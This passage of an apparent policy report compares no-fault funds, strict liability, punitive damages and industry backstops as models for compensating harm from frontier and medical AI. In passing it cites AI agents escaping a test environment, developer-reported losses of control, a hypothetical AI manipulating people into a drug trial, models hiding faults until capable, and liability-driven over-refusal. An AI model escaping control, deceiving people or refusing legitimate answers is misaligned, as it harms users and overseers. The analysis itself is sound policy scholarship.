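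Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a regional court in Frankfurt refused to apply the presumption to an unapproved drug in a clinical trial, so the participant had to prove causation in full. No agency authorises frontier models, so a similar AI law would need a different cutoff, such as the day a developer releases a model. That cutoff could exclude people harmed during a test, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

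Patients can also demand information from the company without first winning a lawsuit. They need facts that justify assuming the drug caused the injury. The company must then disclose known side effects, suspected side effects reported to it, and anything else that bears on whether the harm is tolerable, unless secrecy rules or an overriding interest prevent disclosure. In April 2024 an appeal court in Bamberg ordered AstraZeneca to hand over such data about a clotting disorder linked to its vaccine (dpa-AFX, 2024).

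Courts disagreed about how strong the patient's initial facts had to be. In *Mögliche Ansprüche wegen Impfschaden nach dem AMG (hier verneint)* (2025), Munich's appeal court (OLG München) required the drug to be the more likely cause. The Federal Court of Justice rejected that approach on March 9, 2026, in the case of a woman who had lost all hearing in one ear after a COVID-19 vaccination. osna.fm's *German Supreme Court Overturns Vaccine Damage Ruling* (2026) explains that patients can now get the information even when other causes look more likely. This is sensible because the evidence that the drug was to blame may be in the company's files. Similarly, an AI developer's records of similar failures could help show that its system was to blame when the injured person has seen only one wrong answer.

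Strict liability under the Act has two ceilings. One person can receive up to €600,000, or €36,000 a year, and everyone injured by the same drug can together receive up to €120 million, or €7.2 million a year. If 1,000 people each had losses of €600,000, the second ceiling would cut each payment to €120,000. The company must hold insurance or a bank guarantee for these amounts, so patients can collect even if it goes bankrupt. The Act leaves ordinary fault-based claims intact and does not cap them, so a patient who can prove negligence may sue for losses above the ceilings.

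The German scheme is generous in several ways, but it is slow because a patient whose claim the company disputes still has to go to court. The woman in the March 2026 case was vaccinated in March 2021, and five years later the Federal Court of Justice sent her case back to the appeal court for another hearing.

### Swedish insurance and Japan's relief fund

Sweden's drug companies set up a voluntary insurance scheme in 1978, while the government was considering a law to make them liable. Nearly all the companies that sell drugs in Sweden belong to the scheme and fund it. A patient applies to the insurer and has to show that a drug more likely than not caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The insurer can refuse a claim if the patient should reasonably accept the side effect, given how serious the illness was and how much good the treatment could do.

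Patients can ignore the insurance and sue, but those who take its money give the insurer any claim for damages they have against the company. In practice this resembles the choice between an award and a lawsuit under the VICP, except that Swedish patients do not have to apply to the scheme first.

The scheme limits what it pays to each person and in total. The total limit became a concern after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when the vaccine Pandemrix caused narcolepsy, a lifelong sleep disorder, in several hundred people, many of them children. In 2016 the Swedish parliament agreed that taxpayers would cover these claims if the insurance ran out. A limit that looks adequate for ordinary side effects can be too low when one product injures many people at once.

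Japan set up a relief fund in October 1979, according to a profile of the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which now runs it. The fund was a response to thalidomide and to clioquinol, a stomach drug that caused a nerve disease in more than 10,000 people. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2025) describes the system as prompt relief for people harmed by drugs they used properly. All drug companies finance it through contributions based on their sales, and a company whose drug injured someone pays extra. This gives firms a little more reason to be careful than the VICP's flat tax does.

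A Japanese patient sends the agency medical certificates and proof of having taken the drug. The agency investigates, and the health ministry decides with advice from medical experts. The patient doesn't need a lawyer. Benefits follow a fixed scale and include medical costs, allowances and pensions for disabled people and bereaved families. The most severely disabled adults receive roughly ¥3 million (about $20,000) a year. The fund pays nothing for pain and suffering and excludes mild injuries and certain drugs with frequent severe side effects, including many cancer drugs.

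The scheme is much faster than a court. PMDA reported 1,261 decisions, including refusals, in the year to March 2025. The agency completed 88.2% of them within six months of the claim, and only 3.5% took more than eight months. The Bruesewitzes waited more than seven years for a decision from the VICP.

Japanese patients keep their right to sue. The fund is meant for injuries that nobody is liable for, so it does not pay if a company's liability is already clear. If liability becomes clear later, the fund stops paying and takes over the patient's claim up to the amount it has paid.

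### The British payment and the COVAX programme

Britain's Vaccine Damage Payment is the simplest of the four schemes. The government introduced it in 1979, after public alarm about the whooping cough vaccine, and it pays a lump sum of £120,000 to people severely disabled by certain vaccines. Claimants do not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the vaccine caused their disability and that they are at least 60% disabled. Someone who needs round-the-clock care for 50 years gets the same amount as someone who just meets the threshold.

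By May 2019 the scheme had accepted 941 claims and paid about £75 million, an average of about 24 successful claims a year. In April 2026 Britain's public inquiry into the COVID-19 pandemic called it inadequate. The inquiry recommended raising the maximum payment above £200,000 and helping more people, partly because neurological injuries are hard to measure as a percentage. Since the payment is not meant to cover a person's losses, the right to sue matters more in Britain than in the other three countries.

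COVAX, the international programme that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries, had a no-fault compensation scheme covering 92 low- and middle-income economies. The scheme paid lump sums for deaths and permanent impairments, and donors funded it through a small charge on each dose. Claimants did not need a lawyer. Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the programme reached people in conflict zones and in countries whose courts or insurance markets worked badly.

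Anyone who accepted a payment from the COVAX fund gave up all related legal claims. People who refused the money could still try to sue, but governments had promised to cover the manufacturers' liability before receiving doses, so a victim who won would have been paid by her own government. COVAX also based its lump sums on national income per person, so the same injury brought a much smaller payment in Malawi than in a richer country. For many claimants, the right to sue had little practical value because they could never have brought a lawsuit, so even an imperfect payment was probably better. This is a reason to have the fund, but it doesn't justify requiring claimants to give up the right to sue.

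| Question | Germany | Sweden | Japan | Britain | COVAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Death or substantial injury from authorised drugs | Injuries from member companies' drugs | Serious side effects of drugs used properly | Severe disability from listed vaccines | Death or permanent impairment from COVAX vaccines |
| Who pays? | The company that markets the drug, with compulsory cover | Drug companies, through insurance | Drug companies, through levies | Taxpayers | Donors, through a charge on each dose |
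| Must the victim prove fault? | No, but the harm must be intolerable or the labelling inadequate | No | No | No | No |
| How does the victim show cause? | Presumed if the drug was capable of causing the injury | More likely than not | With medical records, which officials review | Through a medical assessment | With medical records, which reviewers assess |
| Is there a ceiling, and who pays above it? | €600,000 per person and €120 million per drug; the company, if at fault | Limits per person and in total; the state, for narcolepsy | Fixed benefits; the company, if liable | £120,000; the maker, if liable | A formula based on national income; nobody |
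| Can victims still sue? | Yes | Yes, unless they take the insurance money | Yes | Yes | Not after accepting payment |

### Whether makers pay twice

Manufacturers object that such a scheme makes them pay twice, once through the levy and again in court. Suppose a drug causes a patient €400,000 of losses, an industry fund pays him €150,000, and he then sues the maker and wins. If the court ignored the fund's payment, he would receive €550,000 in total, and the industry would have paid €150,000 too much.

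The usual solution is to offset one payment against the other. Britain's 1979 Act requires courts to treat the government's payment as an advance on any damages. Under that rule, the court would order the maker to pay only the remaining €250,000, and the patient would receive €400,000 in total.

But this rule creates a smaller problem, because the maker at fault pays only €250,000 for a €400,000 injury and its competitors cover most of the difference through the levy. Japan's rule deters better because the fund takes over part of the patient's claim. The maker would owe the patient €250,000 and the fund €150,000, so it would bear the whole loss and its competitors would get their money back.

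Offsets give manufacturers less certainty than the 1986 vaccine law did, because a company would still have to contribute to the fund, defend lawsuits and risk a very large verdict. Supporters can reply that the remaining lawsuits will mostly be serious. Patients with modest losses have little reason to sue if they receive compensation for most of those losses within six months, but patients with huge losses and evidence of concealment still have a good reason. If an AI developer has concealed a known danger, lawsuits of this second kind are the ones the public most wants brought.

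### No-fault compensation for medical AI

In 2021, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett made the best-known case for applying no-fault compensation to medical AI. They argued that AI systems that advise doctors strengthen an older argument for compensating medical errors in general without proof of fault, because they are hard to fit into negligence law.

Like the radiologist under the RISE Act, a doctor who follows a usually reliable tool may have acted reasonably even when the tool is wrong. The developer can say it tested the tool well, and the hospital can say it bought a good product. All three may have taken reasonable care, in which case the patient has no negligence claim. If one of them did not, the patient may spend years finding out which.

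Because the proposal covers medical error in general, nobody has to decide whether the doctor or the software made the mistake before paying the patient. A fund for AI injuries alone would invite that dispute in every case. But even a general fund must distinguish an error from an illness that took its course. Sweden's separate patient insurance scheme for health care pays for a missed diagnosis if an experienced specialist would have got it right. The scheme therefore assesses the quality of the decision without blaming anyone for it. Its standard will need revising as AI tools come to outperform specialists, because a patient could then be harmed by a mistake that even a good specialist would have made but a good tool would have avoided.

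If hospitals or taxpayers paid for the fund, it would need a right to recover its costs from developers of defective products, so that developers still had a reason to be careful. Japan's fund has such a right against drug companies.

Tran finds wide support among scholars for no-fault compensation when a technology is opaque and responsibility is spread among many parties. The scholars disagree mainly about who should pay. Tran doubts that a government should underwrite private AI firms unless it takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it.

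### Injuries that cross borders

Tran's 2026 paper extends the idea to harm that AI made in one country causes in another. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets others download and adapt. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, she may have a claim against the local company. Whether Meta owes her anything is unsettled, and she would first have to establish which country's courts and laws apply.

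Tran sorts cross-border risks by how complex they are and how quickly they need a response. A bad diagnosis has an identifiable victim and a measurable loss, so private insurers may be able to cover it. Harms such as the gradual spread of false information have no clear victim or end date and resemble environmental damage more than drug injuries. Tran uses COVAX as the model for compensating accidental injuries to individuals where insurance and courts are weak. Tran also considers strict liability, pooled funds, a rule that directs all claims to one party, and risk-sharing between states, but deliberately does not propose a particular institution.

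If all claims were directed to one party, the patient would know whom to sue. Nuclear law does this by making the reactor's operator liable. Tran points out that a reactor operator is a large firm with substantial capital, whereas the company closest to an AI injury may be a start-up. Directing claims to the frontier developer would ensure that the liable company could pay, but it would also have to pay for another company's mistakes.

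COVAX had advantages that an AI fund would lack. It bought or received vaccines centrally and could charge for each dose, and governments agreed to its terms because they urgently needed the vaccines. Nobody counts the uses of a downloaded model, although a levy on developers' revenue might work for models they run themselves. COVAX's payment formula would also be a poor model if developers funded the scheme. It sets lower payments in poorer countries, so developers would pay least for injuries where people have the least protection.

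### A missed melanoma under German and Japanese rules

A man in Bonn goes to a clinic because a mole has changed shape. The clinic uses a diagnostic model that a small German company built on an American developer's frontier model. The diagnostic model classifies the mole as harmless, and the doctor sends him home. Nine months later a surgeon removes the mole and finds a melanoma that has spread to his lymph nodes.

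Suppose first that Germany applied its drug rules to the model. The patient whose melanoma it missed would claim against the small company, because that company put the diagnostic product on the market. Luther's *Pharmaceutical Entrepreneurs vs. Contract Manufacturers* (2025) describes how drug companies press their contract manufacturers to take on this liability by contract. A frontier developer could instead use its bargaining power to leave the liability with the small company. Compulsory insurance would at least ensure that there was money to pay the patient's claim. He could also demand the company's records of other melanomas the model had missed.

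He would probably still lose. If the model misses 4% of melanomas and dermatologists miss 8%, a court could find its errors tolerable, as the Mainz court did with the vaccine's side effects. Even then, he could have a claim if the instructions omitted a known weakness, such as poor results on moles under the nails. The presumption of cause also might not help him, because it lapses when something else could have caused the injury, and melanomas can spread even when diagnosed promptly.

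The model is not actually a drug, so Germany's new Product Liability Act would apply if the company put it on the market on or after December 9, 2026. The Bundestag passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). It puts the EU directive into German law but leaves drugs under the Medicines Act. Freshfields notes that other products will therefore face considerably stricter standards than drugs.

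The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), would help him in several ways:

- Because the frontier developer is American, he could pursue its EU importer or representative as well as the developer itself.
- If he proved a defect, the court would presume that it caused an injury of the kind such a defect typically causes.
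- The doctor's own mistake would not reduce what the companies owed him.
- The law drops the old ceiling on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries.

He would still have to prove a defect, and a model that outperforms most dermatologists may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. Under the bill, a product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. But his case would be much stronger if the developer had already fixed this weakness in an update and the company had failed to install it, because the law makes manufacturers responsible for missing safety updates while they control a product.

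Japan's relief fund covers drugs and certain other medical products but not diagnostic software, so he would receive nothing today. If Japan extended the fund to such software, he would send in his medical records and could expect a decision within about six months. He would not have to show that the model was defective or that its error rate was unacceptably high. The fund compensates people for harm from products that were used properly, so harm from even an excellent model's mistake could qualify. He would get his medical costs and perhaps a pension, but nothing for his distress, and he could still sue.

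But the extension would need careful drafting, because Japan's fund does not pay patients whose drug failed to work, and a missed melanoma is more like that failure than like a side effect. Officials would also have to judge how far the cancer had spread nine months earlier, since the model can be responsible only for what happened after the first appointment. Their task would be easier if the model had wrongly diagnosed cancer and he had lost a toe to unnecessary surgery.

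## Strict liability for exceptionally dangerous activities

Supporters of strict liability want companies that build frontier models to pay for the harm their models cause, however careful the companies were, as a quarry does for its blasting. This would need no compensation fund or list of recognized injuries. Victims would have to prove in court that a model caused their harm, but not that it was defective.

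The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI development to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, because all of these remain very risky even with safeguards. The institute also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few developers have access to the evidence.

### From a flooded mine to the American tests

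The rule comes from an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*. In 1860 water from John Rylands's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had hired contractors to build the reservoir and knew nothing about the shafts, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay. The judges reasoned that anyone who collects something on their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes does so at their own risk, at least when this is not a natural use of the land.

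American courts turned this into a rule for abnormally dangerous activities. The American Law Institute's 1977 summary lists six factors for courts to weigh, including how risky, common and useful the activity is and whether it suits its location. The 2010 version requires only that the activity create a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

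Handling toxic chemicals does not always lead to strict liability. In 1979 a rail tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, at a yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost almost $1 million. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold the chemical's shipper strictly liable. Proper care of the tank car would have prevented the leak, so the judges thought negligence law could deal with it.

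Frontier AI plausibly meets the 2010 conditions, because nobody knows how to make a general-purpose model reliably safe and few companies can afford to train one. Renee Henson argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that the rule suits AI because its creators admit they do not know what good or harm it can do.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School expects courts to resist applying strict liability for exceptionally dangerous activities to frontier AI. Dangerous abilities will probably spread to many developers, which would make it harder to call the activity uncommon. Courts have also generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to companies that sell them. In 1985, for example, Oregon's Supreme Court declined to apply it to a handgun maker because the danger came from misuse of the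 gun.

The gun comparison works well when a poisoner gets help from a model. It is much weaker for the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from the company's own test environment, much as the water escaped from Rylands's reservoir. A legislature could settle both cases by declaring frontier development abnormally dangerous.

### Making developers weigh whether to release at all

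Negligence law makes people justify how they carry out an activity, but seldom the choice to do it at all. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court will consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

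Suppose a developer has taken every precaution known to experts, and its new model still has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is $50 million, and the developer expects to earn $30 million from releasing the model. Under a negligence rule, the developer would owe nothing if a court accepted those precautions as reasonable care, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $50 million to earn $30 million, so it would wait. If researchers then found a safeguard that halved the risk, the expected cost would fall to $25 million and the release would become worthwhile.

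Weil thinks developers should decide this way. They know more about their systems than regulators do, and sometimes the responsible choice is to hold a model back until safety methods improve. He expects strict liability to slow a release only when the expected harm approaches the benefits.

Ramakrishnan replies that a company can be negligent simply for doing something that is too dangerous. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. The British judge Lord Reid wrote in 1951 that nobody should play cricket on a ground where doing so unavoidably creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer that released a dangerous model and then said it could not have prevented the harm. He has found no developer that has tried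 this defence.

He is probably right about what courts can do, but that only partly answers Weil. When a family sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, the company responded that its testing had been thorough and state-of-the-art. Weil worries that such a defence could succeed even if the best available testing left a large risk.

### The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill

In July 2026 the institute published a second model bill for state legislatures alongside its product liability proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, and makes developers strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following:

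- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The deaths, injuries and property damage can build up over twelve months. SB 3444 would have used a similar threshold to protect developers instead.

The bill applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, a figure placed in brackets so that states can change it. Because this threshold applies to the company rather than to each model, the bill also covers the company's smaller models if they could cause harm on this scale. It does not cover a company that has never done such a large run, however dangerous its models are. This gap will widen as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

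Suppose one frontier developer releases a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. A second frontier developer trains the model further in computer security, and criminals use the modified model to black out a city, causing $3 billion in damage. Both developers are jointly and severally liable, so the victims can collect the full amount from either. The developer that pays can then recover part of it from the other, according to how much each contributed to the harm.

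The developer that released the weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of the release. If the blackout came in the sixth year, the developer could argue strongly that it owed nothing under the bill. A time limit makes some sense because a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and after five years criminals could probably find a more capable model elsewhere.

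The bill prevents developers from passing this liability to their customers by voiding any contract that makes a hospital or power company cover a frontier developer's damages. It also stops developers from using their terms of service to force victims into arbitration. Independent deployers, cloud providers, users and universities have no liability under the bill, though people can still sue them under other laws. Deployers can share the liability under the institute's product liability bill, however.

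As with SB 3444, a slightly larger death toll could change who wins a lawsuit, though under this bill it would help the victims. If deaths accumulated slowly, the first families to sue might not know whether the total would reach 100. A more serious weakness is that the bill does not require insurance, because a leading developer could pay for the $3 billion blackout but not for a pandemic.

### Punitive damages for near misses

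Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that it preferred to hold companies responsible only for actual catastrophes, and only where their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil objects to both conditions. He argues that best practice may not be good enough when nobody has solved the technical problem, and that liability for an actual catastrophe comes too late, because a company whose system has killed a million people will be bankrupt and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

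Weil would therefore make developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the system has also shown that it will deceive people in ways its developer did not intend, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far more harm. Weil would add punitive damages because the developer took that larger risk.

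The amount depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss is $100 million. The developer and its insurers together can pay at most $10 billion, a hundredth of the harm. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss is 10%. If a court charged $1 billion for each near miss, the developer would expect to pay $100 million, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

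If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the court would have to charge $100 billion for each near miss. The developer and its insurers could pay only $10 billion, so they would still pay nothing for most of the risk. Weil acknowledges this limit and suggests that lawmakers may need to require approval before release if near misses prove rare.

Compulsory insurance would raise the amount a developer could pay. If developers had to carry another $40 billion in cover, the maximum payment would rise to $50 billion, half of the $100 billion charge. Regulators would set the requirement by estimating the largest harm a system was likely to cause. But some states, including California, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. Unless lawmakers there changed that rule, the extra insurance would cover only ordinary damages.

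The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the trial participants won $5 million for their injuries, a $1 billion punitive award would be 200 times as large. A civil penalty set by statute and paid to the state might fare better.

Developers might also respond by fixing the small failures that lead to lawsuits but not the underlying flaw. Weil himself notes that a more situationally aware system might behave well until it could do something more ambitious. Training that taught a model to hide its faults would reduce the developer's punitive damages without making a catastrophe less likely.

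### Pricing the risk of an escaped pathogen

Weil's plan requires courts to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Scientists have already tried to estimate this kind of risk for research on dangerous pathogens. That research is the closest comparison with frontier AI because few institutions do it, an accident could kill people worldwide, criminals could misuse the results, and most of the benefits go to the public.

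In 2012, research groups reported creating strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while critics feared it would cause a pandemic. The US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014 and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risks but not the benefits.

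*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed adding the expected cost of an accident to the price of the research. Scientists who award grants already compare uncertain benefits with known costs, and could keep doing so once the cost included the risk to the public.

In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, broke out at Pirbright in England after laboratory drains had fallen into disrepair. Prosecutors could not seek damages under negligence law because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and governments bore the losses.

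One way to price the risk of laboratory accidents, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is for governments to make laboratories liable even without negligence and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately and charge safer laboratories less. But they might refuse to cover a small market with enormous possible losses, so the law would probably have to cap liability and leave the public to bear losses above the cap.

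Alternatively, a state body could estimate the risk and charge each laboratory accordingly. A charge also works for deliberate misuse, because nobody has to prove afterwards which published paper helped a terrorist. However, officials have no profit at stake, and interested parties may press them to change the estimate. The same choice would arise for frontier developers, since insurance is better suited to accidents such as an agent's escape, and a charge to criminal misuse.

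Either price depends on an estimate of the risk, and scientists have disagreed enormously about it. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% a year for each laboratory. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory, and the paper multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak.

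The article's mildest pandemic scenario infects 24% of the world's 7 billion people and kills 1% of those infected, or about 17 million people. The article gives 2 million, which does not match its own inputs. A 0.01% annual chance of 17 million deaths is an expected toll of 1,700 a year, which the article rounds to 2,000. Its highest estimate is 1.4 million. The article offers these figures as an illustration for others to challenge.

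In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Ron Fouchier, who works on flu transmission, pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus and that the estimate ignored his laboratory's extra precautions. After lowering the estimated risk to account for each precaution, he concluded that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

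Lynn Klotz challenged that calculation in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015). Fouchier's figures implied one infection in his laboratory every million years, whereas the official statistics implied one every 500 years for a high-containment laboratory. Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not justified any other way of adjusting for the precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) added that workers had caught infections at high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories usually under-report such infections.

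The disagreement would greatly change the price. If each death is valued at $10 million, the mildest pandemic and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability imply a charge of about $17 billion a year for one laboratory. Using Fouchier's probability instead gives about $5,000. His figure is hard to believe because it multiplies several assumed reductions in risk, including a tenfold one for which he had no measurement. But he was right that the risk at an average laboratory may be a poor guide to the risk at an unusually careful one.

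Gryphon's estimate, from the official study, was in between. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, a fiftyfold range. The government lifted the funding pause in 2017 and chose to review risky projects case by case.

An insurer would have even less data on frontier AI. OpenAI has told California's investigators about more than 80 losses of control, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe. Better reporting would help, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that laboratories will report less if accidents and near misses cost them money. They suggest barring insurers from raising premiums after a recent accident. This conflicts with Weil's proposal, which makes developers pay for such events. Lower damages for developers that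 report promptly might be a workable compromise.

| Question | Existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities | Future of Life Institute catastrophe bill | Punitive damages for near misses | Insurance for pathogen research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Harm from the danger that makes the activity abnormal | Catastrophes above the thresholds | Smaller harms that reveal an uninsurable risk | Laboratory accidents, as the law defines them |
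| Who pays? | Whoever carries on the activity | Frontier developers that contributed to the model | The developer and, where the law allows, its insurer | The laboratory's insurer |
| Must the victim prove fault? | No | No | Not under the proposal; punitive damages now usually require recklessness or worse | No |
| How does the victim show cause? | With evidence, in court | With evidence, in court | With evidence, in court | With evidence, in court |
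| Is there a ceiling, and who pays above it? | No general ceiling | None | None proposed; constitutional limits apply | Probably a cap; the public bears the rest |
| Can victims still sue? | Yes | Yes, under this and other laws | Yes | Yes |

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main rule for developers, with some changes. His strongest objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm its models cause, even though much of their benefit goes to other people. Suppose a model would earn its developer $30 million, give hospitals, schools and other users $40 million in benefits beyond what they pay for it, and cause $50 million in expected harm. The public is better off if the developer releases the model, because the total benefit of $70 million exceeds the harm. But a strictly liable developer would hold it back, because it would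 earn only $30 million and expect to pay $50 million in damages.

The same pressure affects individual answers. When people ask how much of a common medicine is safe to take, a clear answer helps nearly all of them, but a few may use it to harm themselves. If the developer pays for every such injury and earns almost nothing from one more helpful answer, it will train the model to refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

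Weil has suggested subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about whether to give any particular answer. A company with a large grant for medical AI would still save money by refusing to answer a question about doses. The government would have to reward particular abilities in particular circumstances, which would take more expertise than a legislature is likely to have.

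The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids much of this problem by covering only catastrophes, but the twelve-month rule brings some of it back. Suppose a developer's models answer health questions for hundreds of millions of people. In one year, their good advice saves 5,000 lives and their mistakes cause 150 deaths. The developer would be strictly liable for all 150 deaths, with no reduction for the lives saved. Lawmakers could count only deaths from a single event, but then the bill would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 150 separate suicides.

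A narrower law might apply strict liability only to especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line consistently. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in complicated software is harder to classify, because defenders need that ability too. He argues that courts would end up weighing a model's risks against the reasons for releasing it, as they already do in negligence cases. The institute's bill partly avoids this difficulty because its thresholds depend mainly on how much harm occurred.

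Negligence may also work better than strict liability when a developer could not pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion choosing between a cautious release of a model and a more profitable one. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the other. Under strict liability, the company would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the cautious release could save the company, because a jury might find that it took reasonable care.

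This is a strong argument against relying on the institute's bill for the very largest disasters. It is weaker against Weil's proposal if the riskier release would also cause more near misses. The drawback of Ramakrishnan's approach is that people harmed by a careful developer get no compensation unless a shared industry fund or the government pays them.

Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a teenager's suicide, because victims cannot see what happened inside the developer's lab. A court could go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful. He is also open to strict product liability for such malfunctions, but that would probably not cover the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the experimental models. Negligence law, however, covers models that a company uses internally.

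Strict liability and negligence can both discourage developers from collecting evidence about their models' dangers, and Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability could make this worse. When a model runs on a developer's own servers, the logs can show that an attacker used it. If the developer releases the weights, victims will often be unable to prove which model the attacker used. A strictly liable developer can therefore reduce its expected damages by releasing the weights, even though this is more dangerous. Under negligence, a jury could hold that choice against it. Because developers still have a reason not to look for dangers under either rule, Ramakrishnan wants government agencies or neutral experts to check how they investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.

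## Shared industry funds and government backstops: oil spills, space launches and terrorism

Under either strict liability or negligence, victims cannot collect more than a company and its insurer have. Supporters of the shared fund position therefore want losses from a catastrophe to be paid in layers, first by the responsible firm and its insurer, then by the rest of the industry, and finally by the state. The state's promise to cover losses above the other layers is called a backstop. American nuclear operators already share losses among themselves, since all of them owe a contribution if one reactor has a very expensive accident. The schemes for oil spills, space launches and terrorism arrange the layers differently and leave different people to bear the remaining losses.

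### Oil spills

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Under the Act, the company responsible for a ship or well is strictly liable for clean-up costs, damage to natural resources and economic losses. If a spill closes a bay to fishing for a season, a fisherman can claim lost earnings even if the oil never touched his boat. The company's only defences are an act of God, an act of war and the conduct of certain third parties.

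The owner or operator of a ship of more than 300 gross tons generally has to prove that they can pay for an oil spill before the ship uses American ports, usually with a guarantee from an insurer. The guarantee has to match a liability cap that depends on the ship's size. For a large double-hulled tanker, the cap was $2,500 per gross ton after a 2022 adjustment, so the owner or operator of a 100,000-ton tanker (by gross tonnage) would owe up to $250 million. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022) raised the caps in line with inflation, which keeps them from shrinking in real terms, as the VICP's $250,000 payments have done.

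The company loses its cap if it caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the clean-up. An AI law could likewise remove the cap for a developer that broke its own published safety framework or hid an incident.

Victims first ask the company responsible for the spill to pay. If it refuses, or has not settled after 90 days, they can sue it or claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund. If the fund pays, the government tries to recover the money from the company. The fund can also reimburse a company that has paid more than its liability cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, but it can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill.

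Most of the fund's money came from a tax on oil, lately nine cents a barrel. The tax expired on December 31, 2025 (IRS 2026). Congress had also let it lapse in 1994 and 2018, and later revived it each time (The Tax Adviser). The fund can operate without the tax for now because it earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than it had recently been spending, but one very large spill could change that.

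The fund pays for spills of any kind of oil, but the tax authorities decided in 2011 that crude from oil sands was exempt from the tax. Its producers get the fund's protection without paying for it. An AI fund could easily repeat this mistake if it charged only developers above a computing threshold but compensated victims of any advanced model.

Tanker spills in most other maritime countries fall under international treaties, which the United States has not joined. These provide three tiers of compensation:

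- The shipowner is strictly liable up to a cap based on the ship's size, at most about $125 million, and generally has to carry insurance.
- An international fund raises the total available for one spill to about $280 million.
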